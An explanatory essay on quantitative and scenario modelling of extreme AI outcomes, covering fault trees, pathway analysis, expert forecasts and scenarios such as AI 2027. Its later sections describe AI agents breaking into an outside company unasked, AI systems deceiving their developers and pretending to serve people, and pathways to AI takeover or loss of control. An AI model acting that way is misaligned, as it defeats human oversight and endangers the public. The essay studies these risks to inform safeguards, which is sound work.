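# Modelling unlikely but extreme consequences of advanced AI, and using the results to guide its development

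## What counts as an extreme outcome of AI, and why model one?

Modelling the extreme outcomes of AI means working out, before any has occurred, how advanced systems could cause harm or good on a vast scale, how likely that is, and what would change the odds. Developers and governments can use the results to decide what to build, what to test first and what to hold back. Most of the methods are older than modern AI. People who study AI have borrowed heavily from nuclear engineers, aviation regulators and defence analysts, who had to reason about accidents and wars they had seldom or never seen.

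### Risk as three questions

A definition from the nuclear industry underlies much of this work. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions:

- What can happen?
- How likely is it?
- If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each set of answers makes one row of a list, containing a scenario (s), its probability (p) and its damage (x). The risk is the whole list, R = {(s, p, x)}, with one triplet for every scenario the analyst can think of.

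Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, which they defined as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. Likewise, a dangerous ability in an AI system, such as finding flaws in software, is only a hazard. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticize the safety frameworks of leading AI companies for setting thresholds on such abilities without measuring the risk itself, which depends on who would use the ability, against which target, and how that would lead to harm.

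No list of scenarios can be complete. Critics of a 1975 American study of reactor accidents said they were less worried about the scenarios it included than about those it left out. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a row called "other" for every scenario not yet imagined. An analyst must give that row a probability too, and can always use as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. That fact carries some weight after thousands of reactor-years of experience, but very little for a kind of AI system that is a few months old. Kaplan and Garrick also noted that the alternatives to building a reactor have unimagined consequences as well.

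### Why rare events can dominate the total

The quickest way to turn a row into a single number is to multiply the event's probability, usually per year, by its consequences. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives this as the common formula for expected loss.

Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people. Its expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year, the same as for a technology that kills exactly 1,000 people every year. But the chance of at least one accident in 30 years is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3 percent. In roughly 97 of 100 such periods, the accident never happens, and an analyst who averaged past losses would put the risk at zero.

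The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next year's. Neither is a safe assumption for AI. If the chance started at 1 in 1,000 and doubled every year, the total chance would pass 3 percent after five years.

The invented figures below put the same accident beside two lesser ones. They assume at most one event a year.

| Invented scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
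|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local accident | 1 in 2 | 100 | 50 | 52.1% |
| National disaster | 1 in 50 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.1% |
| Global catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The global catastrophe would make up about one in 520 harmful events but 80 percent of the expected deaths. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large losses make up this much of the total. A safety programme that worked only on the accidents people actually see would not prevent most of the expected deaths.

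Kaplan and Garrick still disliked multiplying probability by damage. It treats a small chance of enormous damage like a large chance of minor damage, and they thought the two were "clearly not the same thing at all". A country can cope with 1,000 deaths a year, but a million in a month might overwhelm its hospitals and government. They wanted decision-makers to look at the last column, which gives a "risk curve" when plotted against the number of deaths.

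### Catastrophes, existential outcomes and extreme benefits

The number of deaths does not settle what kind of outcome a row describes. A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale from which recovery is possible. Where "very large" begins varies from study to study, and statutes draw the line elsewhere again. An existential outcome has no way back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three:

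- **Human extinction.** No member of the species is left alive. A disaster that killed billions and left survivors would fall short of it.
- **Irreversible collapse of civilisation.** People survive but have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasted for centuries would still be recoverable if rebuilding remained possible.
- **Permanent loss of human control over the future.** People may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have no meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic means of getting it back.

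Loss of control could happen without a disaster. Governments and firms could hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each handover sensible on its own, until nobody could reverse them. The total probability of an existential outcome therefore includes the chance of reaching one gradually as well as the chance of reaching one through a catastrophe. To use invented numbers again, if the chance of an AI catastrophe this century were 5 percent, and the chance of it leading to an existential outcome were also 5 percent, the catastrophe route would contribute 0.25 percent. If gradual loss of control added 0.5 percent, an analyst who studied only catastrophes would miss two thirds of the total.

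Each outcome also needs its own evidence. Evidence that an AI system could wreck the world economy is not evidence that the survivors could never repair it, but people often treat the first claim as proof of the second. Anyone who claims the damage would be permanent needs to explain why every route to recovery would stay closed.

High-impact outcomes include good ones. PMCSA (2021), a paper from the office of the New Zealand Prime Minister's science adviser, recommends that decision-makers count the "upside of uncertainty" along with the harms. For AI, the upside could be very large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert surveyed gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famously hard questions in mathematics. Comparable advances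 in medicine or energy would affect far more people. The results of a model that includes only harms will always favour not building AI, because, as Kaplan and Garrick argued, no risk is acceptable by itself and people accept one only for the benefits that come with it.

### Scenarios, forecasts and risk models

A scenario is a sequence of events that could happen, described without claiming that it will. For example, an AI system that runs part of a power grid might misread a fault and black out several countries. A forecast gives a probability or a date for a defined event, such as a 2 percent chance that, before the end of 2035, an error by an AI system leaves 50 million people without power for a week. A risk model links a source of danger to a harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity. A model of the blackout would cover how many grids rely on such systems, how often a system errs,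 how often an engineer catches the error in time, and how many people a long blackout harms. (The example and its figures are invented.) Sienicki and Sienicki, who give no probability of extinction, warn against mistaking possibilities for established forecasts.

A forecast needs to specify both an event and a period. For example, Murray and colleagues recount that the American aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. This requirement defines both the event and the exposure over which to count it.

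Estimates of AI risk can vary widely depending on the outcome and the end date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage. For a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the median estimate by 2050 was 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. With 2030 as the end date, the estimates were 0.08 percent and 1 percent. A journalist could quote either 62 percent or 0.08 percent as "the risk from AI according to experts".

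The period is just as easy to misreport. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent "within the next decade". The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) repeats that period, but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly but a few lines later restates the claim as "by 2030". If the chance were the same every year, 10 percent over ten years would mean about 1 percent a year, while 10 percent over the four or so years to the end of 2030 would mean about 2.6 percent a year, more than double.

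Hubinger's figure also shows why the phrase "low-probability" is in dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that same month that 10 percent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* (International Business Times, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts about lesser catastrophes, such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of loss. They put 18 of 24 AI risks above 10 percent by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians, by contrast, are 1 percent or less for a far deadlier event by the same year. Experts disagree about which of these events are unlikely, so an analyst who puts that word in the name of the subject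 has taken a side.

### Deep uncertainty

Part of the spread in these figures comes from deep uncertainty. *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (2014) gives the usual definition, which is that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, either the model that links their actions to the consequences or the probabilities to put into it. Roulette does not involve deep uncertainty, because everyone agrees how the wheel works and what the odds are. With advanced AI, analysts disagree about whether very capable systems would tend to escape human control at all, and those who agree on the mechanism still disagree on the probabilities. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

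Models can still be useful in this condition, for purposes other than prediction. Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*, a profile of a policy analyst at the American research institute RAND, describes how sceptics of military simulation challenged model builders as the British fleet sailed south during the Falklands war of 1982. The sceptics said that the builders knew the forces on both sides in detail and had a month, so they should be able to predict the battle. The builders declined and said that their models were only for "insight", which satisfied nobody. Steve Bankes, also at RAND, gave the word a definite meaning with what he called exploratory modelling, in which the analyst uses simulations to map a large set of assumptions onto their consequences rather than to predict. A decision-maker can then see which assumptions lead to disaster, even if nobody can say which are true.

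### Why model early, and the basic doubt

The main reason to model extreme outcomes in advance is that it may be impossible to learn from them afterwards. Air-crash investigators learn from one accident how to prevent the next, but extinction would leave no investigators, and after a permanent loss of control nobody could act on their findings. People could learn from a recoverable catastrophe, but only after it had done terrible harm. This reason holds whether the true probability is 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

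The other reason is that design choices are easier to change early. Before release, a developer can limit what a system may do without approval, or leave it unconnected to a payment network. This takes some engineering time and may lose the developer some customers. Once banks, hospitals and ministries have built their work around the system, the same change disrupts all of them, and many will resist it.

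A model can help with such choices before it contains any numbers. Murray and colleagues point out that a written chain of events shows where the largest uncertainties lie, and so which tests to run next. It can also reveal that two abilities, each tolerable alone, are dangerous together, or that a whole set of routes to harm depends on one step that a safeguard could block. Adding numbers makes errors easier to see. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the next year's losses do not change, its builders have to explain why, whereas almost any result could fit a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

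Shendruk argues that a figure such as 10 percent sounds scientific and so gives undeserved authority to a wild claim with no data behind it. Hinton partly concedes the point, since he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Kaplan and Garrick had answered the same complaint about reactors by distinguishing frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which measures someone's state of knowledge. On this view, people need probabilities precisely when data are scarce. For example, someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow is as confident of that win as they would be of drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They can have that degree of confidence without the race being run many times.

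That explains what a 10 percent forecast means, but not how well founded it is. One person may reach 10 percent after years of testing AI systems and another after reading an alarming article. Kaplan and Garrick proposed showing how sure the analyst is of the estimate by reporting a spread of possible frequencies instead of a single one. They also claimed that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same spread. That is plausible for a turbine with a long service record, but it looks much too hopeful under deep uncertainty, because people with the same evidence disagree about which model to use it in. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that predictions in such conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

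## How is a feared outcome turned into a pathway that can be examined?

A claim that AI could end humanity is hard to test, and gives engineers nothing to fix, until someone explains how it would happen. Even people who are sure of the danger find this hard to explain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

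A pathway is the chain of causes from a first event to a final harm. To build one, analysts define the harm, look for sources of danger that could lead to it, and write down the steps in between. They then mark every barrier that could stop the chain and estimate how likely each step is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the writing of steps "scenario building" and the rest "risk estimation". It argues that analysts need the scenarios to avoid missing whole routes to harm, and the estimates to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it.

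### Working backwards with a fault tree

To build a fault tree, an analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and asks what would have to happen for it to occur, then asks the same about each answer. A branch stops at a basic event, such as a valve sticking, which is simple enough that the analyst can estimate its probability from tests or records. Gates join each event to its causes. An AND gate means the event happens only if all the causes below it happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

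Consider again an AI system that runs part of a power grid. An automatic cut-out should block any command from the system that would overload the lines. The top event is that, at some point in a given year, a harmful command gets past the cut-out and causes a blackout. The tree has three basic events, with invented probabilities:

- **X:** the AI system misreads a fault and issues a harmful command (0.10).
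- **Y:** an intruder feeds the system false readings, and it issues a harmful command (0.05).
- **B:** the barrier fails, because the cut-out is out of order when the command arrives (0.02).

The top event requires B and either X or Y. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one of X and Y is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145. Multiplying this by 0.02, the chance of B, gives 0.0029, or about 1 chance in 345 each year.

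Engineers also list the combinations of basic events that would be enough to cause the top event, called cut sets. A cut set is minimal if it is no longer enough when any one event is removed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {B, X} and {B, Y}. Their probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001, which add up to 0.003. This sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the years in which all three events happen, but the error is small when the events are rare. In a tree with thousands of basic events, the list is often more useful than the total because it shows any single failure that could cause the disaster alone and any event that appears in many sets.

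Here B turns up in both, which affects where a safeguard does most good:

| Change | New chance of a blackout | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Halve B | 0.00145 | 50% |
| Halve X | 0.00195 | 33% |
| Halve Y | 0.00245 | 16% |
| Eliminate X | 0.00100 | 66% |
| Eliminate Y | 0.00200 | 31% |

Halving B halves the risk, while halving X cuts it by about a third. Keeping out every intruder would reduce the risk slightly less than halving the number of misreadings would. A better cut-out would also help against causes of harmful commands that nobody has thought of, provided those commands also have to get past it, which is a strong reason to put a safeguard where the branches meet.

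But the tree doesn't include cost. The cut-out already works 49 times in 50, and halving its remaining failures might be far more expensive than halving the misreadings. Adding a second cut-out might be cheaper. Even one that failed 1 time in 10 would reduce the risk by 90 percent, as long as it failed independently of the first.

That condition is easy to assume but often false. Suppose an intruder usually attacks the cut-out too, so that the cut-out fails half the time during an intrusion but still only 2 percent of the time otherwise. The chance of a blackout rises to 0.0269, more than nine times the first answer. The priorities also change, because halving X would now reduce the risk by less than 4 percent, while halving Y would reduce it by 46 percent. Touzet and colleagues criticise published attempts to quantify AI risk for tending to overlook such dependencies. They could matter a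 great deal for AI, because when a company uses one AI model to supervise another with similar training, the supervisor may add little protection as a second barrier.

### Working forwards with an event tree

An event tree starts from a first event and follows what could happen next. At each point where a barrier might work or fail, the tree splits. Suppose the harmful command has got through, with a probability of 0.0029. Neighbouring grids may disconnect themselves in time to keep the blackout local, which they do 90 percent of the time. If they don't, operators may still restore power within a day, which they manage 80 percent of the time. (These figures are also invented.)

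| Ending | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| The blackout stays local | 0.00261 |
| It spreads to several countries, but power returns within a day | 0.000232 |
| It spreads, and power stays off for longer | 0.000058 |

The chance of the worst ending is about 1 in 17,000 a year. Each probability in the tree has to be conditional on everything before it having happened. Operators' record on ordinary local faults would be a poor guide to the 80 percent figure, because they would be trying to restart the grid with several countries without power.

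Analysts can join a fault tree, which traces an event's causes, to an event tree, which traces its consequences, as the 1975 American study of reactor accidents did. Engineers call a common simplified version a bow-tie diagram. It separates barriers that prevent the event from those that limit the damage, so analysts can see whether a developer has worked only on prevention.

### Adapting the methods to AI

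A reactor engineer can build a fault tree from the plant's drawings, but AI developers have no equivalent to those drawings. Touzet and colleagues explain that training fits billions or trillions of free variables to data, so developers have no complete plan of a model's internal logic. They therefore cannot list the model's parts and the ways each one fails. Analysts need another way to search for hazards without leaving large gaps.

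Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposes describing every risk along the same seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? |
| Competency | Does the harm come from something the AI does well, or from a failure? |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, from an AI, or from both together? |
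| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or do several cause it by interacting? |
| Linearity | Does the harm follow a simple chain, or does it involve feedback and cascades? |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those directly involved, or spread to others? |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? |

Political instability following mass unemployment, for example, would be a second-order harm. Chin uses the answers to choose safeguards that work for a whole class of risks. Checking customers' identities helps against many kinds of deliberate misuse but does little about accidents. For those, Chin recommends clearer accountability and investigating the causes of past incidents.

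The dimensions can also guide a search, because an analyst can look for combinations that nobody has studied. By simple multiplication the table allows 192 of them. Many make no sense, and Chin examines only six risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental damage
- geopolitical conflict

Chin chose the first three because leading AI companies already test their models for the relevant abilities. The other three have different combinations of dimensions and are, in Chin's view, increasingly credible as sources of catastrophe. (Chin's threshold for a catastrophe is harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.)

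For each risk, Chin writes down a hazard, an event, a consequence and any other contributing factors, then draws the steps as a flowchart. For weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin classes the knowledge as no more than a hazard because it also has medical uses. The flowchart makes it possible to look for a safeguard at each step. Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" to "threat modeling" because the latter implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none.

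The classification still depends on judgement. Chin says the harm from these weapons is confined mainly to those directly involved, but an infectious agent could spread to people who had no part in the attack. Two careful analysts could fill in the table differently and arrive at different safeguards.

Estimating the probability of each step is harder still, because few steps have a record of failures like a valve's. One compromise is to use bands instead of exact figures. Touzet and colleagues give the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which places dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact categories. If nobody can defend the figure 0.0029, it is more honest to report "between 0.1 and 1 percent". But the bands widen quickly when steps are combined. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 and 10 percent, given the steps before it,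 the probability of the whole chain is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

Touzet and colleagues also found that published AI scenarios tend to cover only one kind of risk and seldom trace the whole path from hazard to harm. Many stop at what a model can do, which is like estimating X in the fault tree above without examining B.

### Each arrow needs its own evidence

The gap between what a model can do and an existential outcome is the subject of what Sienicki and Sienicki call the pathway-and-barrier approach. They lay out a route through catastrophe as a series of arrows:

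hazardous AI activity → real-world effects → spread on a large scale → failure to intervene → catastrophe → failure to preserve or rebuild → existential outcome

They call the sequence illustrative because some stages could happen together and a pathway could start partway along. Each step from one stage to the next needs a separate argument, and the evidence comes from different fields. Tests on a model may show that it can break into a control system. Whether the damage would then spread is a question for engineers, since it depends on how the world's infrastructure is connected. Whether survivors could recover depends on biology, farming and history. A model's high score on a mathematics test is not evidence for any of these later steps.

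Extinction requires the most to go wrong, because people live far apart and in very different conditions, and some could adapt even after a global disaster. Intervention, survival, adaptation and preservation would all have to fail. A fault tree would place these failures under an AND gate, so severe harm does not by itself imply extinction.

The wording of the top event can hide this requirement. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which "all or almost all humans are killed". If 99.9 percent of people died, about 8 million would survive, so humanity would not be extinct. The wording suits the paper's aim of building public support for prevention, because almost everyone wants to prevent both extinction and near-extinction. An analyst who wants a probability of extinction needs a separate tree for each.

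Extinction requires many things to fail, but that doesn't necessarily make it very improbable. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. A disaster that destroyed them would break several barriers at once, just as the intruder in the fault tree could disable the cut-out.

In a 2025 report, researchers at RAND examined specific ways humanity could go extinct, including nuclear war and engineered pathogens, and asked what AI could contribute to each. The Los Angeles Times reports that they concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments built AI into the chain of decisions, or if an AI system gained unauthorised access.

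Those two conditions would sit under an OR gate, so a government that kept AI out of its launch decisions would close one branch but would still need to protect its systems against intrusion. The finding holds only as long as governments keep the barrier it depends on, which they could choose to remove.

The researchers were less reassuring about pathogens. They wrote that recent progress in AI could transform the design of synthetic ones, and described a scenario in which an attack spread through large populations in several places. People would oversee and carry out that attack, not an autonomous AI, so barriers that work against human attackers, such as policing and laboratory controls, would still matter however capable the AI system was.

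### An argument about one arrow

Breaking a pathway into steps can also show where two people disagree. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, argues that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In lectures included in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. He thinks a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government, and might succeed, as early as 2027.

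Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, agrees that the incident deserves serious concern. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the break-in, on what might follow. As an AI company handed over more of its work, rogue agents could gain control of its operations and the development of future systems. If governments and armies depended completely on those systems by then, the agents could seize power by force. Steckler thinks this last step is much harder than many people suggest.

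The incident is evidence about the early links in the pathway, because it showed that agents would break rules and attack outside systems without anyone asking them to. It is almost no help in judging whether a government could lose control of its army. Better evidence on that would be how much armed forces rely on AI and whether they could still operate if they switched it off.

Steckler and Christiano could support some of the same safeguards even if they disagree on the answer. Steckler argues that poorly controlled AI in armed forces is already dangerous, and that many measures against that danger would also make a takeover less likely. In a fault tree, those measures would reduce the probability of an event that belongs to several cut sets.

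Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to the slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, dismisses most talk of machines with wills of their own. It finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. But it still calls for careful study of the actual pathways to catastrophe, and accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Examining a pathway requires an account of what the agents did and what could have stopped them, but not a theory of whether they wanted anything.

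### How many complete pathways are there?

A review called AIxrisks tried to collect the pathways that researchers have already described. According to the press report RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* ("95 scenarios of AI catastrophe"), the reviewers screened 3,184 documents and kept the 58 that described at least one complete route to an existential outcome. From these they drew 95 scenarios and sorted them into eight families under three headings:

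- **AI gradually takes control of the future.** A single uncontrolled system takes power, or several independent systems do, or a coordinated group does, or people hand over authority little by little.
- **A few people hold the power.** AI supports a totalitarian regime, or economic inequality deepens as machines displace workers.
- **AI makes people more destructive.** Someone creates a fatal invention, or armies automate war.

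RBC-Ukraine gives 60, 1 and 3 scenarios for the three headings. These add up to 64, not 95, so the breakdown is unreliable. Even a correct breakdown would mean little. The reviewers warn that the number of scenarios in a family does not indicate its probability, and that the list is not exhaustive. A family may be large only because researchers like to write about it.

Fewer than 1 document in 50 passed the screening, but a broad search always brings in many irrelevant documents. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, appears to describe the same project and sets out its criteria. The organisers exclude documents that only cite other people's pathways, or that take a pathway for granted and discuss how to prevent it. They worry that researchers and policymakers may be working from different pathways, or from ones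 that nobody has examined.

A complete pathway may still be weak, since an author can describe every step without having evidence for any of them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the tacit assumptions behind predictions of existential risk from AI, and found that these concerns centre on power-seeking machines that seize critical infrastructure or even all of humanity. For each family of predictions, the reviewers set out the sequence of events so that experts can judge the steps one at a time. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, who co-wrote AIxrisks, expects the collection to help people track dangerous processes and notice early signs of trouble.

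### Sudden and accumulating pathways

Some of those sequences are much easier to draw than others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. On a decisive pathway, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a very capable AI system, leads directly to the existential outcome. On an accumulative pathway, smaller harms gradually combine to weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The same trigger might have done little damage a few decades earlier. Writers on global risk use "polycrisis" for a similar idea, in which several crises worsen one another and together do more harm than they would separately.

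In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a pathway in which harm accumulates without a hostile machine or a coordinated plot. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens. People who refuse to replace workers with AI lose out to competitors. Companies that do replace workers grow richer and use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

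Fault trees and event trees suit decisive pathways, which have a recognisable first event and barriers that either hold or fail, but they handle accumulating pathways badly. In the grid example, suppose that operators come to trust the AI system and test the cut-out less carefully, so that B rises by half every year. After five years, B would have grown from 0.02 to about 0.15, and the yearly chance of a blackout from 0.0029 to about 0.022, more than seven times as high. X and Y would not have changed, and nobody would have seen an accident.

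An analyst could redraw the tree each year with a new value for B, but that value would have to come from outside the tree. It might depend on whether blackouts occur, because every year without one gives the company another reason to cut the staff who do the testing. A fault tree cannot represent this loop, since no event in it can be among its own causes. The pathway that Kulveit and colleagues describe consists largely of loops. It also lacks a clear top event, because people lose influence over the future gradually, with no identifiable moment of loss.

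For pathways that are not linear, Chin recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst maps who controls what and what information each controller receives, then looks for commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked as designed. This analysis can expose the careless testing of the cut-out before anything has broken. It does not produce a probability, so an accumulating risk is easy to leave out of a table of numbers.

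Event trees are still useful for part of an accumulating pathway. Kasirzadeh's version ends with a trigger, and an analyst can draw an event tree for that trigger in a society that has already grown fragile. The takeover story that Steckler disputes also involves years of growing dependence before a sudden seizure of power. A tree could cover the seizure, but its probabilities would depend on how much dependence had built up.

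## What do written scenarios and exercises add?

A written scenario can include things that a fault tree leaves out, such as companies reacting to competitors, voters reacting to the companies, and people growing used to trusting machines for years before anything goes wrong. But a writer can also gloss over a step that nobody has evidence for, and readers may not notice.

Herman Kahn developed scenario writing at RAND in the 1950s, describing possible futures for the American military in stories written as if by people living in them. In France, Gaston Berger started instead from futures he wanted and used them to guide public policy. Pierre Wack brought scenarios to the oil company Shell in 1971. Two years later, the oil shock surprised many firms that had only extended past trends.

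Practice varies, but scenario planners usually follow four steps:

1. **Choose the driving forces.** These should matter a great deal and could go either way. Anything predictable, such as an ageing population, belongs in every scenario.
2. **Build contrasting futures.** Each one combines the forces differently and explains how the world got there.
3. **Test today's policies against each future.** A plan that works in only one of them is a gamble on that one.
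4. **Name early signs.** These are events that people could observe soon and that would show which future is approaching.

### Ten endings from nine questions

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies this method to advanced AI. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and in whether one dominant developer or many competing ones lead. Each scenario has two endings.

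| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow but useful work | *A bright winter*: cheap AI spreads and society adapts. *Decentralised mayhem*: freely available models fuel a wave of cybercrime |
| Big AI | A few American companies come to dominate the market | *The agent economy*: growth with some competition. *Silicon blackmail*: the companies can defy governments |
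| Diplomacy | Alarming incidents push governments to cooperate | *Licensed utopia*: a licensing regime works. *Unstable pause*: trust breaks down |
| Arms race | The United States and China compete for military advantage | *Hot war*: open conflict. *Multipolar world*: a long and uneasy standoff |
| Take-off | AI systems improve themselves faster and faster | *The cognitive revolution*: great abundance. *Loss of control*: the systems had only pretended to serve people |

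The researchers started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent as possible. They dropped job losses, for example, because those mostly follow from how well AI works without supervision. They then turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a definition. The answer on automated research is yes if AI agents can make the whole process of AI development at least three times faster.

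Nine such questions allow 2^9, or 512, combinations of answers. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that seemed implausible together. For example, it excluded an arms race without automated research because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. Its account of the method lists four exclusions, which by simple multiplication would cut the 512 combinations to 210. The researchers then used their judgement to group combinations that led to similar stories and keep the groups that mattered most to policymakers.

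How often an ending appears across the scenarios does not show how likely it is. The researchers left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, lead to no large-scale misuse. They did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. They also considered giving each scenario a likelihood and decided against it.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts, and their comments changed some of the results. The first version of the arms race scenario ended in acute conflict. Reviewers argued that the two countries might be more careful and settle into a lasting standoff, so the final version has an ending for each possibility.

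The researchers drew five lessons for policymakers:

- AI may speed up its own development.
- A future without disruption is unlikely.
- Existing safeguards may fail as models improve.
- Power may gather in the hands of those who control models, chips and data centres.
- Openness is valuable but needs strong defences against misuse.

The second lesson is a claim about probability, which is odd because the study declined to estimate probabilities. The researchers support it by arguing that even today's AI would change work and culture if enough people adopted it. That may be right, but it is an argument about existing technology, and the ten endings add no evidence for it.

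The study's endings are more useful for testing a policy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a European government decided to run its public services on open-weight models. In *A bright winter*, the decision works well because open models are cheap and plentiful. In *Decentralised mayhem*, hackers strip the safeguards from an open model, and automated attacks overwhelm local governments. In *Silicon blackmail*, an American order restricts the training of large open-weight models, leaving Europe dependent on a few American suppliers. The government could not decide from this exercise whether to go ahead, but it would have some reason to pay for better cyber defence and keep the ability to change suppliers, since both would help in more than one ending.

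Some early signs are easy to find in the stories. The two Plateau endings share a history until one company finishes a giant training run in 2027. Modest results lead to *A bright winter*, and a large jump in ability leads to *Decentralised mayhem*.

Real events seldom point clearly to one scenario, so an official who relies on a single event could easily pick the wrong one. In the Diplomacy scenario, alarming safety tests lead to a pause in AI development, and governments begin to coordinate. OpenAI did pause the training of its most advanced models over safety concerns in September 2026 (Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). But that was a company's decision about its own models, and other developments that year, such as AI systems doing more AI research, fit the Take-off scenario better.

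### AI 2027: one story with dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, took a different approach in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The scenario's lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, a fictional American company automates its own research during 2027 while racing against China, then finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. The story splits into two endings only at that point. In one, the company presses on and the AI kills humanity, and in the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

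The team wrote the story one period at a time, so that each stage followed from the last. They drew on trends in computing and AI performance, expert comments, and tabletop exercises, and took some of the dates from separate models. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were "highly uncertain" and hoped only that the story would resemble reality closely enough to help people prepare.

Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, described the main trade-off in writing detailed scenarios on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague statements are more likely to be true, but working through the details gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any one of them is improbable. As an invented example, if a story has 20 steps, and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Readers may overestimate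 that chance, because vivid detail tends to make a story seem more likely.

The title caused a similar confusion. According to Lifland, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but this was no longer quite true by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can be years later than the single most likely date because delays can be very long. On two forecasting platforms at the time, the most likely date for artificial general intelligence was around the end of 2027, but the median was 2031.

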